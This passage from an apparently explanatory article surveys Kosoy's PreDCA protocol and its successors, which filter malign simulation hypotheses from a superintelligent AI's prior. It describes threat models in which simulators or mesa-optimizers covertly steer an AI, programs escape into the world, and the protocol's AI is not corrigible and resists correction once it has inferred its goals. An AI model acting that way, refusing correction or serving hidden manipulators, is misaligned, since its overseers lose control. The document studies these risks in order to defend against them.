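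### Benign, malign and irrelevant precursors

Once the AI has a list of precursors, a classifier puts each into one of three classes. Kosoy set three requirements for it:

- It classifies humans as benign.
- In most malign simulation hypotheses, counted by their total probability, it classifies at least one precursor as malign.
- It classifies the non-human agents in the AI's past as irrelevant if they belong to the ordinary world.

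The third requirement protects T. Without it, the wolf could cause the AI to discard its model of the ordinary world. The second requirement allows the classifier to miss some simulators, and the next section discusses the effects of those errors.

Kosoy suggested several kinds of evidence for the classifier. One is an agent's intelligence score $g$, together with its available computing power. Another is a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience. Designers will probably also know a good deal about earlier AI systems, which would help the classifier recognise them.

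The classes fit alien simulators better than human ones. In Christiano's 2021 retelling, the simulators are our own descendants, and in Wei Dai's version they live in a universe with the same laws as ours. A classifier that called them human would keep the hypothesis containing them and add their goals to those the AI serves, so the attack would succeed without any false prediction. Soto argued more generally that attackers can resemble humans as closely as the details of the AI's hypotheses allow, so a rough model of human thinking would not keep them out. Such a model could also describe only how humans compute, not what they are physically.

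### Whose goals the AI serves

After deleting the flagged hypotheses, the AI infers the goals of the benign precursors in each remaining hypothesis and combines those goals. To compare goals across hypotheses, it first has to put them on a common scale. Kosoy's alternative is a vote in which each hypothesis has voting power in proportion to its prior weight. The winner is a maximal lottery, a random mixture of policies that no other policy is expected to beat in a majority vote.

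Humans pursue their goals imperfectly, so the goals the AI infers will be somewhat ambiguous. Kosoy suspected that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risk.

Kosoy also claimed that the filter protects against much more than simulators. Alignment researchers worry that a learning system might accidentally produce a mesa-optimizer, a part that pursues its own goals. The kind of AI Kosoy has in mind learns only its hypotheses and then calculates its actions from them. Kosoy suspected that this calculation could not create a mesa-optimizer, since it involves no learning. Any mesa-optimizer would then have to be inside a hypothesis, and a plausible hypothesis that contained one would look like a malign simulation hypothesis, which the filter deletes. For the many current systems that also learn their policies directly, Kosoy would treat any learned estimate of future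 reward as part of the hypothesis.

The same reasoning would cover the danger that, when an AI runs programs on an external computer, one of them might simulate a hostile agent that then escapes into the real world. The few defences available in other protocols include running the programs in encrypted form and choosing randomly among many good actions instead of always taking the best. Kosoy argued that in PreDCA, the AI would delete the hypotheses that could lead it to run such a program before those hypotheses could influence it.

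### Metacosmology

To build the classifier, a designer would need some idea of what simulators are likely to be like. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes the name "metacosmology" for a hypothetical field that would study this. Metacosmologists would ask which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life, what goals the resulting minds tend to have, how their civilisations develop, and what resources those civilisations command. They would use the answers to estimate the probability of each specific simulation hypothesis.

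In principle, designers could use these estimates to build what Kosoy calls an "atheist prior", which excludes simulation hypotheses from the start. The AI would then not have to examine precursors. Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The estimates could also help with the more modest second requirement on the classifier, which concerns the total probability of the malign hypotheses it catches. Without some estimate of which simulators are likely, nobody can tell whether a classifier catches most of the total probability of malign hypotheses or only the simulators its designers happened to imagine.

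Knowledge of metacosmology is also dangerous. The more of it a superintelligent AI has, the more simulators can influence the AI, because an AI that can't work out what they would want has little reason to expect any particular interference. People who study the field might become targets for blackmail, and Kosoy says they would have to commit in advance to refusing to give in.

One reader told Kosoy that it was hard to imagine believing any argument of this sort with more than 95% confidence. Kosoy replied that this only shows how little anyone knows about metacosmology. People might find a simulation hypothesis convincing if it alone correctly explained the precise values of physical constants.

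### The weaknesses Kosoy listed

The first of Kosoy's three main concerns about the protocol was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes. Further informal analysis could help, but Kosoy thought that only mathematical research on infra-Bayesian physicalism, especially for settings with several agents, could give enough confidence in the definition.

The second was that a good enough classifier might not be feasible. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one, because it would require knowledge from outside computer science.

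The third was that the AI would not be corrigible, meaning it would not let people correct it or switch it off. Once confident it had identified its precursors, it would defer to its users only as far as the goals it had inferred for them required. If the classifier had mistaken a simulator for a human, nobody could intervene. Kosoy doubted that corrigibility is a clear enough concept to build on, but thought that powerful interpretability tools could reduce the concern. A partial safeguard would be to combine PreDCA with Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which is meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance.

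Soto also worried that the AI would have to separate people's real values from the accidental habits of one civilisation, and that any mistake could shape the future permanently. Kosoy did not consider this kind of lock-in a meaningful concern.

### Is pruning as hard as the original problem?

Soto's main objection was that PreDCA may only move the difficulty of alignment from finding a safe design to removing dangerous hypotheses. Alignment is hard because there are so many possible AI designs, most of them unsafe, and people have little ability to search through them. PreDCA fixes the design, so that the AI's hypotheses alone determine its actions. But the AI has to consider an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and this range might be as large as the range of possible designs. Removing the dangerous hypotheses could then be as hard as finding a safe design. Many other alignment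 proposals depend on approximate ways of pruning a huge search, and Soto saw no reason to expect pruning to be easier in PreDCA.

Kosoy answered that a large variety of attacks does not make defence impossible. Cryptographers face an enormous range of possible attacks, yet they have protocols that are immune to all of them, as long as the assumptions hold and certain widely believed conjectures about computation are true. They prove that any successful attack would contradict an assumption, instead of looking for attacks and ruling them out one by one. Kosoy hoped to turn the informal case for PreDCA into a theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture, of the same kind.

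Soto accepted this reply, which refutes the claim that the number of attacks is decisive. The comparison with cryptography is less reassuring about PreDCA's definitions, because cryptographers can state exactly what it would mean to break a cipher, while the meaning of "precursor" is in doubt. A proof might therefore show only that the AI faithfully serves whoever fits a flawed definition. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the similar point about assumptions that a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

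### Hostile optimisation in the code that updates hypotheses

Another objection is that a hostile process could form outside the hypotheses, in code the filter doesn't examine. A commenter on Kosoy's proposal asked whether a mesa-optimizer has to be inside a hypothesis. If the AI checked every hypothesis in turn, the updating code would be too simple to hide anything. But a practical AI would need elaborate shortcuts to decide which hypotheses to consider and how to revise their weights, and a hostile process could form within these shortcuts.

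Such a process would not need S. It could favour a hypothesis that describes the ordinary world, without simulators, but gets one detail of what people want slightly wrong. The filter would let this hypothesis through because its only precursors are humans and animals.

Kosoy rejected the premise, saying the AI would use an algorithm that provably converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, or at least one that mathematicians had good reason to conjecture does so, rather than improvised shortcuts. Such proofs already exist for some simpler methods, including support vector machines, which learn to sort data into two classes. The commenter replied that this resolved the misunderstanding.

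The subject came up again in the comments on Soto's summary of PreDCA. Soto had argued that an AI that searched imperfectly for the best plan would only be less capable, and that random errors were unlikely to add up to a consistent hostile goal. A reader answered that the errors need not be random, because the search might favour processes that are good at surviving it. Soto agreed and said the same might apply to how the AI updates its hypotheses. There might be as many possible shortcuts as possible AI designs, so the original problem could return in a new form. When the reader complained that PreDCA assumes a future theory of learning that rules this out, Soto conceded that the central piece was missing and that people should be suspicious of optimism about it.

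This theory would have to overcome a difficulty Kosoy has described elsewhere. In general, an agent can't learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because the world contains traps, which are states it can't leave. Kosoy therefore concentrates on what a physicalist agent can learn about mathematics, given plenty of computing power and programs with no harmful side effects. But a guarantee about mathematics would not by itself show that the AI converges to the correct description of its own world.

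Kosoy believes that deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, also has guarantees that nobody has yet worked out. Researchers would have to discover those guarantees and modify the method until it provides the ones they want, or invent a new algorithm. Kosoy calls both options challenging but is cautiously optimistic.

The filter addresses hostile agents that would have substantial weight in the exact posterior, that is, even if the AI updated its hypotheses perfectly. The missing theory would have to address errors in the updating. The 2026 bound by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues covers those errors but not hostile agents in the exact posterior.

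### Finding the user

PreDCA as first proposed would serve every human who could have prevented the AI's creation, including the medieval farmer and perhaps some early hominids. Kosoy soon added a way to pick out the AI's user, based on who influences whom and how quickly.

One agent's influence on another is measured by how much information the second agent's observations would contain about the first agent's actions if the first acted randomly for some interval. Suppose that the AI prints a question. The user reads it and types an answer, which reaches the AI five seconds later. A colleague in another building reads a log of the conversation and sends the AI a message an hour later. Both complete a causal loop with the AI, but the user's is much shorter. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the shortest loop. A refinement is to fix the time allowed and choose the agent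 whose loop carries the most information.

At first Kosoy kept the malign class as well, because a cleverly arranged simulation might make a hostile agent the user. Later, in the exchange with Soto, Kosoy no longer thought the classifier or the model of human thinking was necessary. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out the resulting protocol. For each hypothesis, the AI finds all the agents and identifies the user among them. If there is no user, or more than one, it deletes the hypothesis. It infers the user's goals in each remaining hypothesis, then chooses the policy that does best on average, judging the policy in each hypothesis by the goals of that hypothesis's user.

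The new rule counts every agent whose loop is tight enough as a user, instead of picking only the agent with the tightest loop. Simulators who could see everything the AI does and alter everything it sees might have a tighter loop than any human, in which case an AI that picked the tightest loop would serve them. Under the new rule, the simulators count as an additional user, so the AI deletes the hypothesis that contains them.

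| Hypothesis | Who has a tight loop with the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T, with one person at the terminal | The person | Keep |
| S, where the simulators can step in at any time | The simulated person and the simulators | Delete |
| S, where a fixed program runs everything until the critical moment | The simulated person | Keep |
| S, with a person too roughly simulated to count as an agent and a fixed program | Nobody | Delete |
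| S, with the same rough person, but simulators who can step in at any time | The simulators | Keep, and serve the simulators |

Soto wondered whether simulators could make changes too small for the AI to notice that would delay the signals between the AI and the simulated person until only the simulators were within the threshold. Kosoy replied that S has to match everything the AI can see, or the evidence will rule it out. S therefore has to compute how the person and the AI respond to each other, which preserves the loop. A slight delay would leave the person within the threshold.

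The rule also works only if the real world meets certain conditions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that starts up in a room with a single user, and leaves the extension to groups as an exercise. If a second person were in the room, T would contain two users, and the AI would delete the true hypothesis. The designers also have to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that nothing else in the room exceeds it. Kosoy compares the risk to *The Fly*, a film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleportation machine.

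### Helping an imperfect user

The aim of the revised protocol is called superimitation, which means pursuing another agent's goals much more effectively than that agent does. The AI considers only the user's life before the AI began to influence it, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. A reader of Soto's summary asked whether someone could mislead the AI by destroying or faking evidence about that past. Soto answered that an AI capable enough to be dangerous should also be able to reconstruct the past from the traces such tampering leaves, but acknowledged that this might not always be physically possible.

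The AI could infer goals almost exactly only for agents with extremely high ADAM scores, and those agents already act almost perfectly, so it could improve little on what they do. For a real person, the AI's mistakes about the goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore gives the AI an explicit advantage, such as hardware that runs computations faster than the person can, or runs computations that the person cannot run at all.

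A further refinement changes how the AI weighs the possible users in different hypotheses. The possible users, each with their own goals and beliefs, could bargain over the AI's policy, with the policy that does best on average as the fallback. Kosoy suggests Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the policy with the largest product of their gains over the fallback.

### The agreement conjecture

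One version of S survives the new rule because it contains exactly one user, a full simulation of the real one. The AI can then keep assigning 60% of the weight to S and serve the simulated user in it. Kosoy accepts this because of the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, the claim that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will come to hold similar beliefs.

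The conjecture resembles Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. The conjecture would fail for cartesian agents, whose hypotheses refer directly to their own observations. Suppose Alice is far more influential than Bob. Simulators have more reason to deceive Alice, so a cartesian Alice would be much more suspicious of being in a simulation than a cartesian Bob. Even if both became suspicious, Alice would imagine simulators with a reason to target her, while Bob would imagine different ones with a reason to target him.

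Physicalist agents identify themselves with a program, wherever it runs. If Alice observes Bob closely, a simulation detailed enough to deceive Alice must also run Bob's program. Bob then has the same reason as Alice to expect to be in that simulation, so they give it similar weight. The same applies to an AI that closely observes its user, so neither can believe in S much more strongly than the other.

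If the conjecture is true, the AI will settle on hypotheses that contain the user and that the user would also find plausible if they reasoned as well as the AI does. A hostile agent could then influence the AI only through such a hypothesis, in which the AI still works for the right person. This AI would come close to meeting Kosoy's standard for alignment, which is that the AI should do what is best for the user's goals according to the user's beliefs.

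The revised rule guarantees less than the original. The original rule deletes S, so S can't cause a false prediction at the critical moment. Under the revised rule, S can still cause one, as long as the user ought to have made the same mistake. The simulators in S also control what happens to the simulated user. They could threaten to harm that person unless the AI cooperated, and an AI that cared about the user would have a reason to give in. Agreement about the facts would not prevent this, so the AI would also need something like the commitment to refuse blackmail that Kosoy recommends to students of metacosmology.

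The conjecture is unproved, and it is not yet fully precise because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating and therefore no well-defined posterior. Kosoy also pointed out that the proof might require the two agents to have similar goals. This would make the argument circular, because the AI gets its goals from the user it finds in its hypotheses, so it might need the right goals to reach the beliefs from which it gets those goals. Kosoy hoped to avoid this circularity in a way similar to how Löb's theorem in logic helps certain programs in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and the theorem shows that both do cooperate.

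It is also unclear whether a human user is a physicalist agent. If people are cartesian agents, the conjecture does not apply to them. Kosoy has an early sketch of an AI that would reason from the user's cartesian viewpoint instead of its own. Even if the user is a physicalist agent, the designers would have to give the AI a prior similar to the user's. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that a moderate difference between the two priors would not matter if the AI could learn safely from its mistakes. In a world with traps, the difference would matter, though perhaps not critically.

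### A roughly simulated user

The argument about Alice and Bob requires the simulators to run a full version of the user. If they run only a rough copy that does not register as an agent, the real user has no reason to expect to be in that simulation, so the AI and the user could disagree about it. In the most dangerous result, shown in the last row of the table, the simulators are the only candidates left and the AI serves them.

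Kosoy questions whether this is possible, because a powerful AI would have to find the crude version indistinguishable from a real person. If it is possible, the designers could let the detector accept rough agents. The number of users in the last row would then be two, and the AI would delete the hypothesis.

In T, however, a detector that accepted rough agents would be more likely to find a second candidate in the real room, such as a simple assistant program or a pet, and the AI would then discard its model of the ordinary world.

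### New names and a new bridge transform

Kosoy has renamed the protocol twice. PreDCA became Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), the name *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses for the revised version, and later Computational Superimitation (COSI). The second name matches the framework's new name, formal computational realism.

The framework has also changed in substance. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the original article written with Appel, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection was to its monotonicity principle, the rule that running more programs never makes things worse. Every solution Kosoy knew of at the time required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

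*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) presents a solution, with mathematics by Kosoy. The original bridge transform always leaves open the possibility that every program is running. The new conservative bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as little is running as the hypothesis allows. In the earlier lamp example, the probability that the program runs changes from at least 80% to exactly 80%.

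To apply the user rule, the AI must be able to establish that certain agents are absent, whether it deletes a hypothesis for having no user or keeps it for having only one. Only the conservative transform makes this possible.

The conservative transform also has a new weakness, because making a hypothesis more precise can add new possibilities about what is running, which never happens with the original transform. Ogren gives the example of a hypothesis that specifies nothing about how physics and computation are related. The conservative transform treats them as definitely unconnected, so its output contains no running programs. A filter for hostile precursors would keep this hypothesis as free of agents, while the user rule would delete it for having no user. Neither decision would be based on information about who exists in the universe the hypothesis describes.

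With monotonicity dealt with, Ogren thinks the framework's biggest gap is its lack of a connection to learning theory. Researchers still have to define regret (the reward an agent loses by having to learn) for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, and then prove limits on it. Ogren considers such limits essential for proving that an agent is safe. They would also supply part of what Kosoy relied on to answer the objection about the updating code.

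Progress on the protocol is slow, partly because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* puts it second to the basic theory of agents until that theory is much more advanced. The group working on the theory, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of Kosoy and Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists the group's main interests as how learners can exploit the world's reusable parts, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about one another. The last of these includes attempts to avoid assuming a grain of truth. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that this was also the original purpose of infra-Bayesianism. Recent work that links to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes an April 2026 paper on predicting sequences.

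Money has also been short. CORAL spent about $400,000 in one year, but an appeal on the funding site Manifund to hire a third researcher raised nothing. In 2025, Kosoy announced plans in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* to train more people for the work, but cancelled the programme that year for lack of funding.

Kosoy still hopes that CORAL will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a successor. Someone had worried that Kosoy and Appel might go ahead alone, on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question. Kosoy replied that the researchers would first have to develop the theory much further, test its assumptions against fields such as physics and cognitive science, and study scaled-down models with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Even then, they would go ahead only if another project was about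 to produce an unaligned superintelligence and the other developers refused to pause. Kosoy supports a worldwide moratorium that would also bind CORAL but, without one, does not promise to wait for academic consensus.

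## What deletion and penalties do to learning

A designer with a reliable agent detector would still have to decide how much weight to take away from the hypotheses it flags. If the AI only predicts, the designer can work out the effects from the weights alone, but if it acts, the effects also depend on which mistakes it can recover from.

### A small change in the error bound

If the true hypothesis has prior weight $w$, the AI's total excess log loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Suppose that a filter deletes hypotheses with total weight $d$ and keeps the true one. Rescaling raises the true hypothesis's weight to $w/(1-d)$, so the bound becomes

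$$\ln\frac{1-d}{w}=\ln\frac{1}{w}-\bigl(-\ln(1-d)\bigr).$$

In the running example, deleting S (the world run by hostile agents) means $d=0.3$. If T (the ordinary world) is true, the bound falls by 0.36 nats, from 1.61 to 1.25. A nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The reduction grows slowly with $d$. Deleting 90% of the prior lowers the bound by 2.3 nats. Deleting all but one part in $2^{100}$ lowers it by 69 nats over an endless sequence, the same amount a predictor loses on 100 tosses of a fair coin.

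The total changes so little because two larger changes nearly cancel. The table covers the case where T is true and S gives zero probability to what happens at the critical moment.

| | Excess loss over 20 ordinary observations | Excess loss at the critical moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S kept | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| S deleted before the first observation | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| S deleted after the 20th observation | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

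Deleting S at the start makes the AI worse at ordinary predictions, because S predicts ordinary observations as well as T does. Without S, the coin-toss model B starts with 71% of the weight instead of 50%, and the AI takes longer to discard it. The final weights are the same no matter when the designer deletes S, but the predictions made along the way differ. Waiting to delete S gives the lowest total prediction error, provided the designer knows that the critical moment has not yet come.

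Log loss gives the critical moment the same weight as any other prediction. Suppose the AI can bet at even odds on which picture will appear at that moment, and suppose T is true and gives the usual picture a probability of 0.8. With S on the list, the mixture gives the usual picture a probability of only 0.32, so the AI bets against it and loses 60% of its stake on average. With S deleted, the AI bets on the usual picture and gains 60% on average. The filter therefore improves the average result by 1.2 times the stake, however large the stake is. The case for a filter depends on rare, decisive errors, so an AI whose predictions all mattered about equally would gain almost nothing from one.

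### How much malign weight can escape

A real detector will miss some malign hypotheses. Let $R$ be the ratio of their total weight to the weight of the true hypothesis, which also limits how many questions they can force a cautious AI to ask. If a share $m$ of the malign weight escapes the filter and the truth survives, the new ratio is

$$R'=mR.$$

In the example, $R$ is 1.5. If the 0.3 on S is the combined weight of many malign hypotheses and the filter misses 5% of it, the ratio falls to 0.075. In the simplified count of questions, malign hypotheses can't force any questions when the ratio is below one. Once B has dropped out, the remaining malign hypotheses hold 7% of the weight, and the AI gives the usual picture a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.80. They could still change a decision, but only when the gain if they are right is more than about 13 times the loss if they are wrong.

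The same miss rate is far from harmless when $R$ is large. The table gives the ratio that remains after filtering.

| Ratio before filtering | Half escapes | 5% escapes | One part in a million escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the running example) | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.0000015 |
| 1,000 (Christiano's example) | 500 | 50 | 0.001 |
| $2^{40}$ (Wei Dai's trillion copies) | $5\times10^{11}$ | $5\times10^{10}$ | $10^6$ |
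| $2^{100}$ (Christiano's fear) | $6\times10^{29}$ | $6\times10^{28}$ | $10^{24}$ |

Each time the filter's miss rate halves, the malign hypotheses' advantage falls by one bit. Catching 95% of them takes off 4.3 bits, which more than cancels an advantage of 0.6 bits but barely reduces one of 100 bits. In the 100-bit case, an AI that asked a billion questions a second would still need 2 trillion years, down from 40 trillion. To bring a ratio of $2^{100}$ below one, the filter would have to miss less than one part in $10^{30}$.

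PreDCA requires its classifier to catch a malign agent in most malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability. If "most" means just over half, this guarantees an improvement of only one bit. That is enough when $R$ is below 2, as in the example, but in general the filter has to catch all but a fraction $1/R$. Deciding how good the classifier must be therefore requires an estimate of $R$. Under Cohen's best guesses from 2021, the AI would not need a classifier.

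Testing could not establish that a classifier's miss rate is extremely low. If the classifier caught all of a million malign hypotheses drawn at random in proportion to their weights, the tester could be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about three in a million. Establishing a rate of one in $10^{30}$ would require a mathematical proof, which Kosoy hopes for.

The classifier would also miss some simulators systematically, because if it accepts humans, it will accept simulators who closely resemble them. If such simulators account for one part in 1,000 of the malign weight, the share it misses, $m$, can't fall below 0.001, however well it recognises aliens. Filtering would then reduce a 100-bit advantage to about 90 bits at best.

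A filter can also raise the ratio of malign to protective weight if it deletes too many of the hypotheses that protect the AI by predicting correctly. If the filter keeps a share $m$ of the malign weight and a share $g$ of the protective weight, the ratio changes from $R$ to $(m/g)R$. For example, keeping 5% of the malign weight but only 2% of the protective weight would multiply the ratio by 2.5. This could happen if the detector flagged ordinary worlds in which people had studied hostile civilisations.

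When people's choices are partly random, Christiano expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio $R$. A filter helps more in this case because its effect is also squared. If $R$ is 1,000, catching 95% of the malign weight lowers it to 50, which would cut the number of questions from roughly a million to roughly 2,500.

### A ten-bit penalty on S and on T

A penalty of $k$ bits multiplies a flagged hypothesis's weight by $2^{-k}$. The next table compares a ten-bit penalty with deletion when the filter correctly flags S and when it flags T by mistake. In each case, the AI has made the 20 ordinary observations and is about to reach the critical moment.

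| What the filter does | Odds of S to T | AI's probability for the usual picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Penalises S by 10 bits | 1 to 683 | 0.80 |
| Deletes S | S is gone | 0.80 |
| Penalises T by 10 bits | 1,536 to 1 | 0.0006 |
| Deletes T | T is gone | 0.0001 |

If T is true and the filter flags S, the penalty works almost as well as deletion. The two bounds on total excess loss differ by only 0.0004 nats.

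If S turns out to be true, an AI that has only penalised S can still come to favour it. At the critical moment the AI sees the picture that S predicted with certainty and to which T gave a probability of 0.2. This multiplies the odds in favour of S by five, a gain of 2.3 bits. After five such observations, S overtakes T. The penalty raises the bound on the AI's total excess loss from 1.20 to 7.78 nats. In general, a penalty of $k$ bits on the true model adds at most $k\ln 2$ nats to the bound, whereas deleting the true model leaves no finite bound.

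After a mistaken penalty, T recovers quickly against B but not against S. If T is true, each observation gives on average 0.28 bits of evidence for T over B, so about 36 observations make up for the ten lost bits. But no ordinary observation gives any evidence for T over S, so the odds stay at 1,536 to 1 in S's favor until the critical moment, and the AI reaches it almost certain of the false prediction. When the usual picture appears after all, S is ruled out and T recovers at once, but the AI has already made the one decision the simulators needed.

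A penalty is therefore forgiving only where evidence can distinguish the penalised hypothesis from its rivals.

The best argument for deletion is that even a small weight can affect an AI that searches for the most rewarding action. After the ten-bit penalty, S has about 0.15% of the weight. Suppose that some action earns 1,000 units of reward under S but loses one unit under T. The expected gain is about 1.5 units and the expected loss about one, so the AI takes the action. In general, a penalty of $k$ bits protects the AI only if the reward under S is less than $2^k/R$ times the loss under T. Capping rewards gives limited protection, because a possible gain of 1 outweighs a possible loss of 0.001 in the same way.

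*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a similar weakness in a common safeguard, which trains an AI to earn reward but penalizes it for departing from a model that imitates people. If the imitator gives an action probability $p$, the penalty for taking it is at most $\ln(1/p)$. Suppose S is the only hypothesis under which a person might take a certain action, and S predicts that action with certainty. The maximum penalty is then about 0.5 nats if the imitator gives S a probability of 60%, and 6.5 nats if it gives S 0.15%. It becomes infinite only if S is deleted. A large enough reward outweighs a penalty of 6.5 nats, so the AI "can seize on esoteric possibilities" that the imitator has not completely ruled out.

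*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes replacing the imitator with the cautious one that Cohen and colleagues designed, so that T can block the action even if S has more weight. This remedy doesn't involve inspecting agents.

### Why the filter can't go by a program's form

When the AI's list contains every program, a designer cannot replace agent detection with a rule that deletes programs containing some forbidden piece of code, such as the laws of a universe known to produce hostile civilisations.

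Leike and Hutter define the simplicity-based mixture in two ways, which are equivalent but not necessarily equal. The first is a weighted sum over hypotheses. The second is the sum of the probabilities of all programs that produce the data when a universal computer runs on random bits. The second definition makes clear that infinitely many programs give the same predictions.

If the filter deletes every program containing the forbidden code, someone could still write the same code in another programming language and add a translator. The new program makes exactly the same predictions but does not contain the forbidden pattern. If the translator takes 50 bits, the predictions of S keep at least $2^{-50}$ of their old weight. Deletion therefore amounts to a penalty of at most 50 bits, which is not enough if $R$ is $2^{100}$.

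The unfiltered mixture can also bring S back. Leike and Hutter's list is wider than an ordinary list of computable hypotheses, because it includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The mixture $\xi$ is one of these, so it is on its own list with some weight $w_\xi$. If the filter deletes every program for S but keeps $\xi$, the filtered mixture $\xi'$ still satisfies

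$$\xi'(x)\;\ge\;w_\xi\,\xi(x)\;\ge\;w_\xi\,w_S\,\nu_S(x),$$

where $\nu_S(x)$ is the probability that S gives to the data $x$. S therefore keeps at least a fraction $w_\xi$ of its influence. Deleting $\xi$ as well would not be enough, since Leike and Hutter show that mixing $\xi$ with any other environment on the list gives another universal mixture, and there are infinitely many of these.

The filter therefore has to detect hostile agents in any programming language and inside any mixture. The "atheist prior" that Kosoy suggested would have to do the same.

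A program with no agents in it can make the same false prediction as S and pass a test for agents, but such programs have limited total weight. For example, a program could contain T's description and an instruction to change the picture at one particular moment. An instruction of $e$ bits reduces the program's weight to $2^{-e}$ of T's. If no instruction is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most 1, so all such programs together weigh no more than T, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The same is true of programs that modify some other correct predictor.

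A large $R$ has to come from programs that reach the AI's data by a shorter route than T does. In Christiano's argument, the simulators provide this shortcut. Deleting programs that contain such agents would remove the shortcut, whereas deleting one way of writing those programs only makes it a little longer.

### Two environments with opposite traps

An agent's first action can decide everything that follows. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example with two environments:

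| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | Reward of 1, and the agent may choose again | Reward of 0 forever |
| Action $b$ | Reward of 0 forever | Reward of 1, and the agent may choose again |

The state with zero reward is a trap. An agent's regret is how much less reward it gets than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. A class of environments is learnable if some agent's average regret goes to zero whichever environment in the class is the true one.

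No single agent can learn both environments, although each is learnable by itself. If the agent takes $a$ first with probability $p$, its average regret over a long run is at least $1-p$ in environment 1 and at least $p$ in environment 2. These bounds add up to 1, so the regret in one of the environments is at least one half. More time doesn't help, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only by risking a permanent loss.

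Deleting environment 2 makes the remaining class learnable. The agent then always takes $a$, and it has no regret if environment 1 is true. If environment 2 is true, the agent enters the trap on its first step, and its average regret is 1, which is the highest possible and twice what tossing a coin would have given.

This deletion never lowers expected regret under the AI's own prior. Let $q$ be the prior weight of environment 2. An agent that maximises expected reward already takes $a$ if $q$ is below one half, so deleting environment 2 changes its behaviour only if $q$ is above one half. If $q$ is 0.6, the deletion raises expected regret from 0.4 to 0.6. A designer who deletes the environment must have a reason to think the prior gives it too much weight.

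T and S can form such a pair. Suppose that in T the AI would permanently lose all its reward by giving a stranger control of its computer, while in S the simulators permanently cut off its reward if it refuses. If S has 60% of the weight, the AI hands over control. Deleting S makes it refuse, which is the right choice if T is true but permanently ends its reward if S is true.

A penalty alone can greatly weaken the effect of the prior that Leike and Hutter built to keep an agent following one policy. That prior gives weight $1/2$ to an environment that behaves like the mixture $\xi$ until the agent disobeys, then gives zero reward forever. It gives only $\varepsilon/2$ to $\xi$ itself. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an obedient agent stays 99% sure that the threat is real. A ten-bit penalty on the threatening environment lowers this to 9%, and the agent then disobeys whenever $\xi$ predicts at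 least 10% more reward for doing so, even though it would get no further reward if the threat were real.

A filter aimed at hostile agents leaves most traps in place. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that jumping off a cliff, which involves no simulator, is often irreversible too. The hypotheses that survive the filter would therefore usually still form an unlearnable class. When traps are present, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard (believed to be infeasible for large problems), and this holds with just a few deterministic hypotheses.

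Learning can also be extremely slow without any traps. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent has to enter a password of $n$ binary digits, and a wrong password sends it back to the start. For $n=40$, it needs about 550 billion attempts on average. A predictor that only watched someone else enter the right password would lose at most 28 nats. A penalty of $k$ bits mistakenly placed on the true hypothesis adds at most $k\ln 2$ nats to a predictor's total loss. But an agent that tries hypotheses in order of weight may have to try up to $1/w$ of them before reaching one of weight $w$, and the penalty multiplies this limit by $2^k$.

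### Knowledge, advice and assumptions that act as filters

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposite-trap example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It sorts the known ways around the problem by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, has enough prior knowledge, or can get outside help. A filter supplies prior knowledge, namely that certain worlds are not real.

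Some of the guarantees based on recoverable errors use a weaker measure of regret, which compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. By this measure, an agent that has fallen into the trap has no regret, because every action is now equally bad. Deleting the true environment would then seem harmless, so a fair evaluation of a filter has to measure regret from the start.

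Outside help can make the pair learnable without deleting either environment in advance. Kosoy lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least some minimum chance of choosing the best action. Here the agent needs to ask only once. If the advisor takes $a$ on the first step, the agent can rule out environment 2, because such an advisor would never take $a$ there.

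The full result covers any finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. Once the agent's planning horizon is long enough, the bound on average regret falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the horizon, and the number of questions grows in proportion to that root. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore divides the bound by ten and multiplies the number of questions by about ten.

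Kosoy's algorithm itself relies on deletion. The agent takes an action only if every hypothesis still on its list gives the advisor some chance of taking it. A single hypothesis could therefore block an action forever, however small its weight, and a penalty would make no difference. The algorithm solves this by deleting any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold $\eta$. The chance that it ever deletes the true one is at most

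$$\eta(N-1).$$

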